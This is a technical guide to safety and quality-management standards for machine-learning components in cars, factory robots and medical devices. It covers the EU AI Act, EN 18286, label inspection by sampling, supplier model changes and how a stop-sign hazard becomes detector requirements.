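In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Machine makers assess risks, usually with ISO 12100, and then design safety functions, such as stopping a robot when somebody comes near. ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels from a to e for these functions, and ISO 10218 sets specific requirements for industrial robots. These standards are voluntary. Since the machinery sector has no quality standard of its own, many makers use ISO 9001.

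A performance level can make a trained model seem safer than it is. Level d, a common choice for robots, corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours, but that calculation counts hardware failures and leaves out wrong answers from working hardware. If workers approach a robot ten times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss somebody about once every 1,000 hours, however reliable its hardware is. IEC TS 62998-1, on sensors that protect people, is more relevant because it also deals with how well a sensor detects them.

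The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It isn't obvious whether that includes a model whose parameters never change after release. The wording could include such a model because its behaviour evolved during training, or exclude it because its behaviour no longer evolves once the product is on sale. A maker should settle this with the assessment body early, because it affects both the cost of approval and its position under the AI Act.

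Makers can find guidance on machine learning in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which applies to any sector. It puts AI technology in class I if existing safety standards are sufficient, in class II if the team can close the gaps with additional measures, and in class III if nobody yet knows how to close them. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Teams should check whether the parts they need have been published before promising a customer that they will follow them.

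| Sector | Document | What it requires or offers | Force | Edition or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | IATF 16949 | Quality management for suppliers | Certifiable; binding through contracts | 2016 |
| Cars | UN vehicle regulations | Tests and processes for approval | Binding where countries apply them | In force; new rules in progress |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Control of hazards from malfunctions | Voluntary; commercial certificates available | 2018; third edition in draft |
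| Cars | ISO 21448 | Control of hazards without malfunctions | Voluntary | 2022 |
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety life cycle and assurance argument for AI | Guidance, with requirements for teams that claim conformity | 2024; revision planned |
| Autonomous products | UL 4600 | A safety case | Voluntary | Third edition, 2023 |
| Medical devices | ISO 13485 | Quality management | Certifiable; binding in the US | 2016 |
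| Medical devices | US Quality Management System Regulation | ISO 13485 with additions | Binding | In force since 2 February 2026 |
| Medical devices | ISO 14971 | Risk management | Voluntary; regulators recognise it | 2019 |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Software life cycle | Voluntary; regulators recognise it | 2006, with 2015 amendment |
| Aircraft | DO-178C | Tracing and testing of software | Accepted means of compliance | 2011 |
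| Aircraft | ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and assurance of machine learning | None yet | Draft; target 31 December 2026 |
| Aircraft | EASA's AI proposals | Specifications for trustworthy AI | None yet | First proposal awaits EASA's response to comments |
| Machinery | EU Machinery Regulation | Health and safety requirements | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery | ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1, ISO 10218 | Risk assessment, safety functions, robot safety | Voluntary | 2010, 2023, 2025 |
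| Any | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice on AI in safety functions | Guidance | 2024; TS 22440 to follow |

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed how it applies to products. The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. A component is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and that product must undergo third-party conformity assessment. An assessment that a product needs only because of other risks, such as radio interference, no longer counts.

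A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The amendment narrowed the first criterion to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems that serve solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, performance or quality control don't meet it. The second criterion remains, so a maker can't avoid the Act by calling a detector for emergency braking a convenience feature.

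It is less clear whether "failure" includes a miss by a detector in working order. Most people would say that a smoke alarm has failed if it stays silent during a fire, and that reading fits the law's aim of protecting health and safety. An engineer using ISO 26262's definition might disagree. Makers are safer assuming that such a miss counts as a failure.

The duties the Act imposes on a high-risk component depend on which section of Annex I lists the product's law. Section A includes the medical device regulations, and the Act's duties apply directly to high-risk components in those products. Section B includes the laws on cars and aircraft. Almost none of the duties apply directly to high-risk components in these products, which can include a car's pedestrian detector. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

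For products in Section A, the European Commission may limit duties under the Act that sector law already covers, but only if the sector law provides equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. For instance, a maker of medical devices might be spared some of the Act's risk management duties because medical device law already has equivalent ones. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit, for which products and on what conditions. Until then, makers should plan for all the duties.

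The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems. For components of products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Products on sale before that date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that sells the first unit of a tumour detector in July 2028 can keep selling that model unchanged without meeting the new duties, while a competitor that starts in September has to meet them from the first sale.

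Machinery has moved from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, but the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until suitable standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act. They will have one law to follow instead of two, but they don't yet know how its AI requirements will be worded.

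### One person detector in two products

Suppose a supplier trains a model to find people in camera images and offers it to a car maker and a robot maker. The car maker wants it to trigger emergency braking for pedestrians, and the robot maker to stop a robot arm when a worker comes near. The model performs a safety function in both products, but the rules differ from the third step onwards.

| Step | Car | Factory robot |
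|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Brake for pedestrians on public roads | Stop the arm when a worker comes near |
| Safety function | Yes | Yes |
| EU product law | Type approval, including UN rules on emergency braking | Machinery Regulation |
| Quality standard | IATF 16949 | ISO 9001 |
| Safety standards | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1, ISO 10218, IEC TS 62998-1 |
| Machine-learning guidance | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC TR 5469, later TS 22440 |
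| AI Act requirements | When the Commission writes new vehicle rules; no fixed date | By 2 August 2028, if the detector is high-risk |

No standard appears in both lists, although IATF 16949 builds on ISO 9001 and ISO/PAS 8800 draws on TR 5469. The car maker has more specific guidance on machine learning, while the robot maker has to work out how general advice applies to its product. But the robot maker has a firmer date for new AI requirements. The robot's detector counts as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment, so whether those requirements apply could depend on how the unclear phrase about self-evolving behaviour is read.

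The engineering differs too. Stopping a robot arm is usually safe, so a false alarm mostly just interrupts production, unless workers get annoyed and switch the detector off. A car that brakes hard for a person who isn't there may be hit from behind, so its maker has to treat false alarms as a hazard from the start.

The supplier can use the same records of its data and training for both customers, but an ISO 26262 integrity level doesn't translate into an ISO 13849-1 performance level. Tests with pedestrians on a road also don't show that the model can recognise a worker in a welding mask who is kneeling behind a pallet.

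## Setting up quality management for data, training and suppliers

The supplier of the person detector can use the same data and training records for both customers, but only if it kept those records while doing the work. A QMS specifies in advance who keeps which records and when. Most QMS standards use the vocabulary of factories and design offices, so a machine-learning team first has to work out what the terms mean for its own work.

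### Translating the factory's terms

Design inputs are the requirements from which designers work, and quality standards call for them to be reviewed and approved. Training images are design inputs too, because they contain much of what the written specification leaves out. Adding a folder of images should therefore be done with the same care as adding a requirement. One person proposes the addition, another approves it, and the team records where the images came from, which ones it left out and why. The team uses the hazard analysis to decide which images it needs.

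Labelling is a production step. A factory gives its workers written instructions, trains them, inspects a sample of their output and marks each batch so that, if one item is defective, it can find the others. The same controls apply to the work of people who draw boxes around signs in images. Teams tend to forget to record which version of the instructions each label was made under. If the rule for half-hidden signs changes, they need to know which labels follow the old rule.

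The labelled test images measure the model, so they need calibrating, as factory gauges do. A gauge that reads a millimetre short will pass bad parts and reject good ones, and wrong test labels do the same to models. To calibrate a test set, someone relabels a sample of it from scratch, at set intervals and whenever the labelling instructions change.

Inspection can't fully check a trained model, just as it can't fully check a weld. ISO 13485 requires makers of medical devices to validate processes like these, which means showing that they consistently give the planned result. One way to validate training is to repeat it. Suppose a team trains its detector five times with the same data and settings but different random starting points. Four of the models miss between 40 and 45 of 1,000 test signs, and the fifth misses 80. Even if the team ships one of the four better models, its training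 process isn't under control, and the next retraining may turn out as badly as the fifth run. The team needs to log the bad runs as well as the good ones to detect this problem.

The component's output depends on more than the trained model. For example, raising a detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes it report fewer signs, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. The team should therefore control the model, its data and labels, the training code, the input and output processing, and the settings as one version. Developers can compute a hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) for each file and list all the hashes under one release number.

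Many teams start from a model that another company has trained on general images and then train it further on road signs, which makes the pretrained model a purchased part. The buyer usually can't inspect the original training data, so it has to rely on its evaluation of the supplier and on its own acceptance tests. Those tests need newly collected images because the supplier may have trained its model on publicly available ones.

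In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends that a test record include the data and model versions, the expected and actual results, and whether the component passed. The data version is needed to interpret a score, since the same model might score 97% on last year's test images and 91% on this year's. If the component failed, the record should also state how critical the failure is, and the record of the later retest should refer to the original record and describe the fix. AESIA also recommends keeping a version history of software libraries and third-party components.

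| Quality process | Machine-learning work | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of design inputs | Choosing training images | Source, place and date; exclusions and reasons; who approved them |
| Production | Labelling | Version of the instructions, labeller, date, batch, inspection result |
| Calibration | Re-labelling a sample of test images | Disagreements found, labels corrected, scores affected |
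| Validation of a special process | Repeated training | Data, code, settings, random seed and results of every run |
| Version control | Freezing a release | Hashes of the model, data, labels, code and settings |
| Purchasing | Accepting a pretrained or rented model | Supplier evaluation, agreement, exact version, acceptance tests |

### What Article 17 and EN 18286 require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a QMS. The provider is usually the company that sells the system under its own name. The requirement will apply directly to the maker of a high-risk tumour detector, but not to the maker of a car's sign detector. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, the European Commission's online edition of the amended provision, lists thirteen elements that the QMS must include, as written policies, procedures and instructions.

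EN 18286:2026 is the European standard for putting these elements into practice. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement by CEN-CENELEC, which wrote the standard, calls it the first to support the AI Act. The table matches each element of Article 17(1) to clauses in the October 2025 draft, following a comparison in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* by the law firm CMS. Some clause titles and numbers changed in the published edition, so a team should check them before copying them into its documents.

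| Article 17(1) | Required element | Draft clauses | For a tumour detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment and changes | 4.4, 9.3 | Who decides whether retraining calls for a new assessment |
| (b) | Design, design control and design verification | 8.3 | A testable requirement for each supported scanner |
| (c) | Development, quality control and quality assurance | 8.4.1 | Test plans with pass criteria |
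| (d) | Examination, testing and validation, and how often | 8.4.2 | Validation before sale and after small changes |
| (e) | Standards applied, and how the provider fills gaps | 4.4.3 | A list of standards with a reason for each gap |
| (f) | Data management | 8.5 | Where scans came from, who labelled them, when to delete them |
| (g) | Risk management | 8.1 | One risk file for the detector |
| (h) | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Collecting reports of missed tumours from hospitals |
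| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | Who reports to the authority, and by when |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 | Who answers a request for documents |
| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 | Where records are and how long they stay there |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | What to do if a model supplier closes |
| (m) | Accountability of management and staff | 5.3 | A named person for each element |

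The draft covers this material in seven clauses. Clause 4 covers the scope of the QMS, the compliance strategy and documents. Clause 5 makes top management responsible. Clause 6 calls for verifiable quality objectives and a plan for risks to the QMS itself, which could include losing the only person who understands the labelling software. Clause 7 covers resources, skills and communication, and clause 8 covers product development from the first idea through data and design to validation. Clause 9 covers operation, suppliers, changes, monitoring, incidents and nonconformities, and clause 10 requires regular reviews of how well the system works.

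Many of these clauses would be familiar to a quality manager in any industry. The more distinctive demand, CMS explains, is that providers translate the law into explicit, verifiable requirements for each AI system and keep the tests that show it meets them. For example, the Act requires appropriate accuracy but doesn't say how accurate a tumour detector should be. Under the draft, the maker would have to write down a figure, justify it, and test against it under reproducible conditions.

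### Quality as legal compliance

ISO 9001 treats quality as meeting the needs of customers and other interested parties. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of EN 18286, instead defines it as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the AI Act places on providers.

This definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out other aspects of product quality. A tumour detector that takes four minutes per scan could meet every legal requirement, and radiologists would still refuse to use it. The definition is also wider, because the Act protects people who aren't customers. A hospital may be happy with a detector that has a high average score but works less well for women. The provider would still have to address the difference, because the Act covers health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft therefore includes an annex on consulting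 the people a system affects.

Complying with the Act takes more than paperwork. Its requirements include risk management, suitable data, accuracy and robustness, so a dangerous detector will often be non-compliant. Defining quality as compliance works less well for harms that lawmakers didn't foresee, and a maker with a broader idea of quality has no reason to give it up.

A maker of medical devices can add the AI Act's quality management requirements to its existing QMS. Article 17(3) allows this for providers that already need a QMS under sector law, and CEN-CENELEC gives ISO 13485 as its example. The maker would go through its existing procedures and add what is missing. Its purchasing procedure already covers suppliers of plastic housings and circuit boards, and now also needs questions about where a dataset came from. Its complaints procedure needs a step for deciding whether an event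 is a serious incident under the AI Act as well as under device law. Data management may need a new procedure, because ISO 13485 has no specific requirements for labelling or training data.

In the 2026 amendment, the European Union clarified that a provider whose QMS is assessed under medical device law can present the AI Act elements as part of that system. The assessor must still examine those elements.

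### What the presumption of conformity covers

A European standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 was published. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

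Providers that follow the standard now benefit from the presumption of conformity, even without a certificate. CMS points out that the presumption is rebuttable. An authority can still ask questions and show that a provider falls short, but the burden of proof shifts in the provider's favour.

The presumption also applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard for the Act has an annex that maps legal requirements to clauses. In the draft of EN 18286, this annex concerns Article 17. Quality management is only one of the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards. Others include risk management, datasets, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

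Suppose that a company follows EN 18286 fully, but its tumour detector misses a third of tumours on one brand of scanner. An authority would presume that the QMS complies with Article 17. It could still find that the detector breaches the Act's accuracy requirement, which the presumption does not cover. The missed tumours might also lead the authority to examine the QMS more closely and rebut the presumption that it complies.

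The limit also affects the choice of assessment route. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product has a high-risk AI component, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules from the Commission) that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 can't meet that condition alone because it covers the duty to have a QMS, which is in a different section of the Act.

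### Choosing between the standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. It deals mainly with how an organisation governs AI. Even a hospital that buys all its AI products can use it, for instance to decide who may approve a new tool. EN 18286, in contrast, is for organisations that provide AI systems and concentrates on the conformity of each system.

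| Standard | Purpose | What it controls | What a certificate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001:2026 | Consistently meeting customer and legal requirements | Any organisation's processes | The QMS met ISO 9001 when auditors examined it |
| ISO 13485:2016 | Consistently meeting customer and regulatory requirements for medical devices | Processes over a device's life cycle | The QMS met ISO 13485 for the devices and activities in its scope |
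| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Responsible development, provision and use of AI | An organisation's policies, risks and activities involving AI | The AI management system met ISO/IEC 42001 for its stated scope |
| EN 18286:2026 | Meeting the AI Act's requirements for providers | Processes for each AI system that a provider supplies | The QMS met EN 18286; this isn't approval of a product under the Act |

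None of these certificates shows that a particular model is safe. Under the AI Act's procedure for outside assessment, in AI Act Service Desk's *Annex VII*, the assessor examines the AI system's technical documentation as well as the QMS.

Companies can combine the standards, and the draft of EN 18286 contains tables that match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. CMS notes that, compared with ISO/IEC 42001, the draft adds topics from Article 17 such as serious incident reporting, monitoring after sale and technical documentation. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has therefore already done some of the work, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity.

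The maker of a tumour detector should keep ISO 13485 and add EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 would be worth the extra work mainly if customers ask for it or the company also uses a lot of AI internally. The car supplier needs IATF 16949 for its contracts. It has no legal reason to follow EN 18286, but could use the clauses on data and suppliers as a checklist.

### The simplified route for small firms

Under Article 17(2) of the AI Act, a provider implements its QMS in proportion to its size, but it must keep the rigour and level of protection needed for its AI system to comply. A small firm might have one person responsible for data, suppliers and records, and keep its supplier evaluations in a spreadsheet, but that person shouldn't both label the test images and inspect the labels.

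The European Union has also widened a more specific concession in Article 63, which used to let only microenterprises comply with certain QMS elements in a simplified way. Since the 2026 amendment, it has covered all small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, that have no partner or linked enterprises. The Commission must specify in guidelines which elements a firm may simplify. The requirements for the AI system itself stay the same.

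The condition about partners could exclude many firms that think of themselves as small. Under the EU's definition, another company generally becomes a partner once it holds 25% of the capital or voting rights, with exceptions for some investors such as venture capital funds. An eight-person start-up that is 30% owned by a scanner manufacturer would therefore not qualify. It could still rely on proportionality. If it counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, it could also use the Commission's simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

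### Inspecting a batch of labels

Suppose a contractor delivers 80,000 boxes around road signs, and the supplier of the sign detector wants fewer than 1% of them to be wrong. An inspector picks 299 boxes at random, labels those signs again without seeing the contractor's work, and finds no errors. This supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because if 1% of the boxes were wrong, a random sample of 299 would contain no errors slightly less than 5% of the time.

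A batch of 80,000 labels that passed could still contain several hundred wrong ones, since 1% of 80,000 is 800. The calculation assumes that the inspector notices every error in the sample. If the inspector notices only 80% of them, the same clean result supports a limit of 1.25% rather than 1%.

The test can also reject good batches. If only one label in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error about 26% of the time, and the batch will fail. The supplier can reduce this problem by inspecting 473 labels and allowing one error, which supports the same 1% limit with the same 95% confidence. The same batch would then pass about 92% of the time. But the supplier has to choose the plan before inspecting any labels. If it starts with 299, finds an error and then extends the sample, bad batches get a second chance to pass, and a pass no longer supports the 1% limit with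 95% confidence.

A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 400 of the boxes are around stop signs at night and all have the wrong class. If every other label is right, the batch's error rate is 0.5%, and a sample of 299 boxes will contain no errors about 22% of the time. The supplier should draw a separate sample from each group that matters for safety.

An inspector who samples only boxes can find those with the wrong class or position, but not signs that have no box. To find unboxed signs, the inspector has to sample whole images and search each one.

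### Following one label defect to its cause

The supplier in this example checked a sample of the boxes. The batch passed without an error, and developers used the images for both training and internal testing. Three weeks later, a developer reviewed 40 false alarms from the internal tests and found that the detector had been right in 17 of them. Each of those 17 images showed a real sign, more than half hidden behind a van or a tree, but nobody had drawn a box around it.

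The developer records a nonconformity, listing the image numbers, the dataset version and the three candidate models trained on it. The quality manager then blocks that dataset version from further training and puts the three models on hold. Nobody knows yet how far the problem extends, so fixing only the 17 images could leave other affected images in the dataset.

The label records show that the contractor worked from version 2 of the instructions until May and from version 3 afterwards. The supplier arranges for 300 images from each period to be relabelled from scratch. It finds that the original labels missed signs in one of the earlier images and in 24 (8%) of the later ones. The same people worked in both periods, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

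Version 2 of the instructions had required labellers to draw a box around every sign they could identify. They kept arguing about where to draw the box's edges when a sign was partly hidden, so an engineer changed the wording to "every clearly visible sign". The labellers followed the new instructions. Replacing the contractor would have been expensive and left the cause in place.

To fix the existing labels, the supplier has people search all the images from the later period for unlabelled signs, then retrains the detector and scores it again. The old test scores are no longer valid, because the test labels counted correct detections as false alarms. A developer who used those scores to choose between models may have picked the one that was worst at finding half-hidden signs.

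Corrective action has to deal with why the defect arose and why inspection missed it. The supplier rewrites the rule so that labellers box any sign that is at least a quarter visible, and adds example pictures to the instructions. Before any future change to the instructions takes effect, two labellers must apply the old and new versions to the same 200 images, and a developer must review the differences. Inspectors also start sampling whole images.

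To find out whether this worked, the supplier chooses 299 images that contain a partly hidden sign and mixes them into the next few batches without telling the labellers. It decides in advance to close the case only if they miss none. Two new labellers, who had learned from a saved copy of version 3, miss four between them, and the others miss none. The supplier withdraws the old file and makes the labelling software display the current instructions. In a second check with 299 different images, the labellers miss none, and the quality manager closes the case.

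A spreadsheet could have held all these records. The supplier mainly needed to record which instructions applied to which labels and to keep the case open after the first check failed.

### When a supplier changes its model without notice

A team that downloads a pretrained model can store the file and compute its hash, and the supplier can't change that copy. A rented model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can replace it overnight under the same name.

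Suppose a hospital product sends each doctor's referral note to a rented language model, which rates how urgently a radiologist should look at the scan. The supplier then updates the model. The new version is better on average, but it now rates notes with the phrase "rule out bleed" as routine. The product's maker has changed nothing and its release list looks the same as before, but the maker tested a model that the product no longer uses.

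The maker should try to prevent this in the contract. Where applicable, ISO 13485 calls for a written agreement that suppliers will give notice before making changes that affect whether a purchased product meets its requirements. For a rented model, the agreement should give the maker a fixed version, enough notice to repeat its tests, and access to the old version until it has approved the new one.

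The amended Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of models, tools, services or components for it to specify in writing the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The article exempts third parties that make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. It doesn't mention notice of changes, so the provider has to ask for it.

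The maker should also read the supplier's terms of use. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to cooperate, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not make this change. A maker that ignores such a clause would take on all the duties of a provider without the information it needs to fulfil them.

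A contract can't show whether the supplier has breached it, so the maker also needs a technical check. It can send the same 500 referral notes to the model every morning and compare the answers with the approved ones. If an update changes 1% of answers at random, the check has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one changed answer. If the update changes only one answer in a thousand, the check will miss it about 61% of the time. The check is more likely to find the changes that matter if the notes are chosen for their importance and include several about bleeding. Many language models also vary their wording between requests, so the maker should compare the urgency ratings rather than the text. It also needs to know how much the ratings vary when nothing has changed.

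A morning check still won't detect a change made at noon until the next day. That delay may be tolerable if a nurse reads every referral anyway, but not if the rating alone decides who waits. In that case, a maker that can't get a version of the model that won't change should run a model on its own computers or leave the function out. A small company may have no power to negotiate with a large supplier, but it should then choose another design rather than accept the risk.

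### Labels, code and tests made by AI tools

AI tools now do much of the work that a QMS used to assign to people. A tool that labels images for a detector is in effect part of the production equipment, and the team should show that it is good enough for that job. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate software used in production and in the QMS. Under ISO 26262, engineers similarly assess whether a fault in a software tool could introduce an error into the product, and how likely they are to prevent or detect it. By these criteria, a tool that labels verification images needs far more scrutiny than one that suggests file names.

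The main difference between automatic and human labels is that a labelling model may make the same mistake on every snow-covered sign, while a tired person makes scattered mistakes. If the detector started from the same pretrained model as the labelling tool, they are likely to share some weaknesses, which the test scores won't reveal. People should therefore label the verification images for safety-critical signs without help from the tool.

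Having a person approve each suggested label is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because someone who sees a plausible box every five seconds for a whole afternoon will probably start accepting boxes without checking them properly. Inspectors should therefore label their sample starting from images with no boxes on them. The team can also add deliberately wrong suggestions to the reviewers' work. If reviewers accept 30 out of 100, they are probably also missing a good share of the tool's real mistakes.

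AI-written code can go through the same review and tests as any other code, but the tests are less reliable if the same tool wrote them. Suppose a dataset stores each box as the position of its centre plus its width and height. A coding tool assumes the position is the top left corner, and writes a conversion program that shifts every box down and to the right by half its size. It then writes ten tests based on the same assumption, and they all pass. More tests from the same tool wouldn't help much, but one example that an engineer worked out by hand would expose the error.

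Tests should be based on the written requirements rather than on the code, and preferably written by a person or tool that hasn't seen the code. The team can check the tests by planting errors. If an engineer puts 20 errors into the conversion program and the tests detect only 12, the tests aren't good enough, whether a person or a tool wrote them. Reviewers also need enough time. When a tool produces in an hour work that takes a day to review, the team has to limit how much it accepts or decide which parts need the closest review, and the QMS should state who makes that decision.

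The record for AI-made work should include the tool and its version, the instructions it received, the date, and the person who accepted the result. It should also include the output itself, such as labels or code, because a hosted tool may later give a different answer or its supplier may withdraw it.

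## Turning a product hazard into requirements on the model and its data

Before a quality process can check images, labels and tests against written requirements, engineers have to derive those requirements from the hazard. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, considers a car that approaches a junction without having detected the stop sign, and derives requirements on the training images from such missed detections. BSI, the British standards body, published this example to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800. It uses the same detector as the paper by Paterson and colleagues.

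### From missed signs to frames

The derivation starts with a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting this number by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Neither source gives a figure, so suppose the car maker accepts one missed sign per 100,000 miles. If the car passes 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles, it can miss at most one sign in 20,000.

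The car also has to detect the sign early enough to stop. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs 53 metres to stop. If the detector works from 80 metres, that leaves 27 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to collect enough frames for a decision. At 60 mph the same car needs 120 metres, so a range of 80 metres is enough only at lower speeds or with harder braking. The requirement should therefore state the assumed speed and braking.

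Hawkins derives three safety requirements for the detector:

1. It must correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, it must report one in less than 1% of frames.
3. It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second requirement limits needless braking, which is also a hazard. The third deals with cases such as a car braking on the main carriageway of a motorway, which could happen if the detector puts a sign meant for exiting drivers in the wrong place.

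The wording of the second requirement above follows Paterson and colleagues. In Hawkins's version, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The intended meaning is clear from context, but a supplier could read this as allowing false detections in up to 99% of frames. Asking someone outside the team to restate each requirement in their own words before anyone builds to it could catch such misreadings.

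Even the clear version doesn't limit how the errors are distributed over time. At 25 frames a second, a 1% rate means one false detection every four seconds on average. That does little harm if the errors are scattered, because the decision component acts only after several detections. But 1% of an hour is 36 seconds, so if the false detections all come from red advertising boards that are each in view for two seconds, the car will detect 18 nonexistent stop signs an hour.

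The first requirement has a similar weakness, because it counts all frames within 80 metres equally. The car in the example covers the first 27 metres in 1.5 seconds and then brakes for another six, so only a fifth of its frames arrive in time to be useful. A detector that missed a quarter of those and none of the later, easier ones would still score 95%. The team should count only the frames that arrive before the car has to start braking.

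### When frames fail together

Suppose that the car gets 20 frames in that time, and the decision component needs 10 correct ones. It then misses the sign if the detector fails in at least 11 frames. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of failure, the probability is

P(missed sign) = Σ (k = 11 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 20. The car would miss about 5 signs in ten billion, which is more than 90,000 times better than the target of one in 20,000.

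If the detector fails in every frame for 5% of signs and in no frame for the rest, it still detects signs in 95% of frames, but the car misses one sign in 20. That is ten missed signs every 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times the tolerable number.

Real detectors are somewhere in between, and *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls the assumption of independence unrealistic. If branches partly cover 2% of signs and the detector finds those in only 30% of frames, it can still average 95% by finding the others in 96.3%. The car would then miss about 1.9% of all signs, nearly 400 times the tolerable number.

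The frame rate therefore can't replace the limit on missed signs. The team should keep "no more than one sign in 20,000" as a separate requirement and treat the 95% as a target for developers.

### What average precision leaves out

Hawkins next combines the three safety requirements into a single requirement that the model's mean average precision for stop signs be at least 0.90. *EPSM* (2025), a paper on safety metrics for driving, lists mean average precision among the measures that developers mostly use for object detection.

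To calculate it, testers first decide which of the detector's boxes are right. They divide the area where the detector's box and the labelled box overlap by the total area that the two cover. The result, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. A common rule accepts a box if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. Testers then calculate two shares:

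- Precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- Recall = correct detections ÷ all real signs

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the car ignores boxes below some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, because the detector reports more signs, but it usually lowers precision, because more of the reports are false. Testers plot precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under the curve is the average precision. Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all classes.

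Restricting the requirement to stop signs was sensible, because a detector that missed every stop sign could still score 42/43, or about 0.98, on an average over 43 classes of sign.

But an average precision of 0.90 for stop signs doesn't ensure that the detector meets the safety requirements. Suppose one detector finds 90 of the 100 stop signs in a test set without any false detections, but never finds the other ten. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its average precision is 0.90 and it passes, although it breaks the 95% requirement. A second detector finds all 100 signs, but one in ten of its boxes is false at every threshold, so it also scores 0.90. A car using the first detector is more likely to drive through a junction without stopping, while a car using the second is more likely to brake unnecessarily.

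The score also depends on the mix of test images. Suppose a detector finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of the frames without a sign. If half of 10,000 test frames contain a stop sign, it makes 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, a precision of 99%. If only one frame in 100 contains a stop sign, as might happen on a real drive, the same detector makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, a precision of 49%.

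Position is harder still, because IoU compares boxes in the image while the safety requirement is in metres. Hawkins proposes calculating distances from the video to show that boxes that fail on IoU also exceed the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, the team needs to show the converse, that every box that exceeds the limit also fails on IoU, which may not be true. Suppose the car estimates distance from the width of the box, and a sign 80 metres away measures 19 by 19 pixels in the image. A box of 20 by 20 pixels around it has a high IoU of 0.90, but it puts the sign at 76 metres, an error of four metres. A car that takes the distance from a map or a lidar might not have this problem.

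*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes overlap measures of obstacle detection for treating many kinds of error alike, even though a box that leaves out the near side of an obstacle is especially dangerous.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single value can rarely define safe performance, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. For the sign detector, it is safest to set separate limits for missed signs, false detections and position error, and to measure them all at the confidence threshold the car will use. Average precision is still useful for comparing candidate models before anyone has chosen that threshold.

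### Stating the conditions

Hawkins's second requirement on the model is that it must reach the same score across a range of conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

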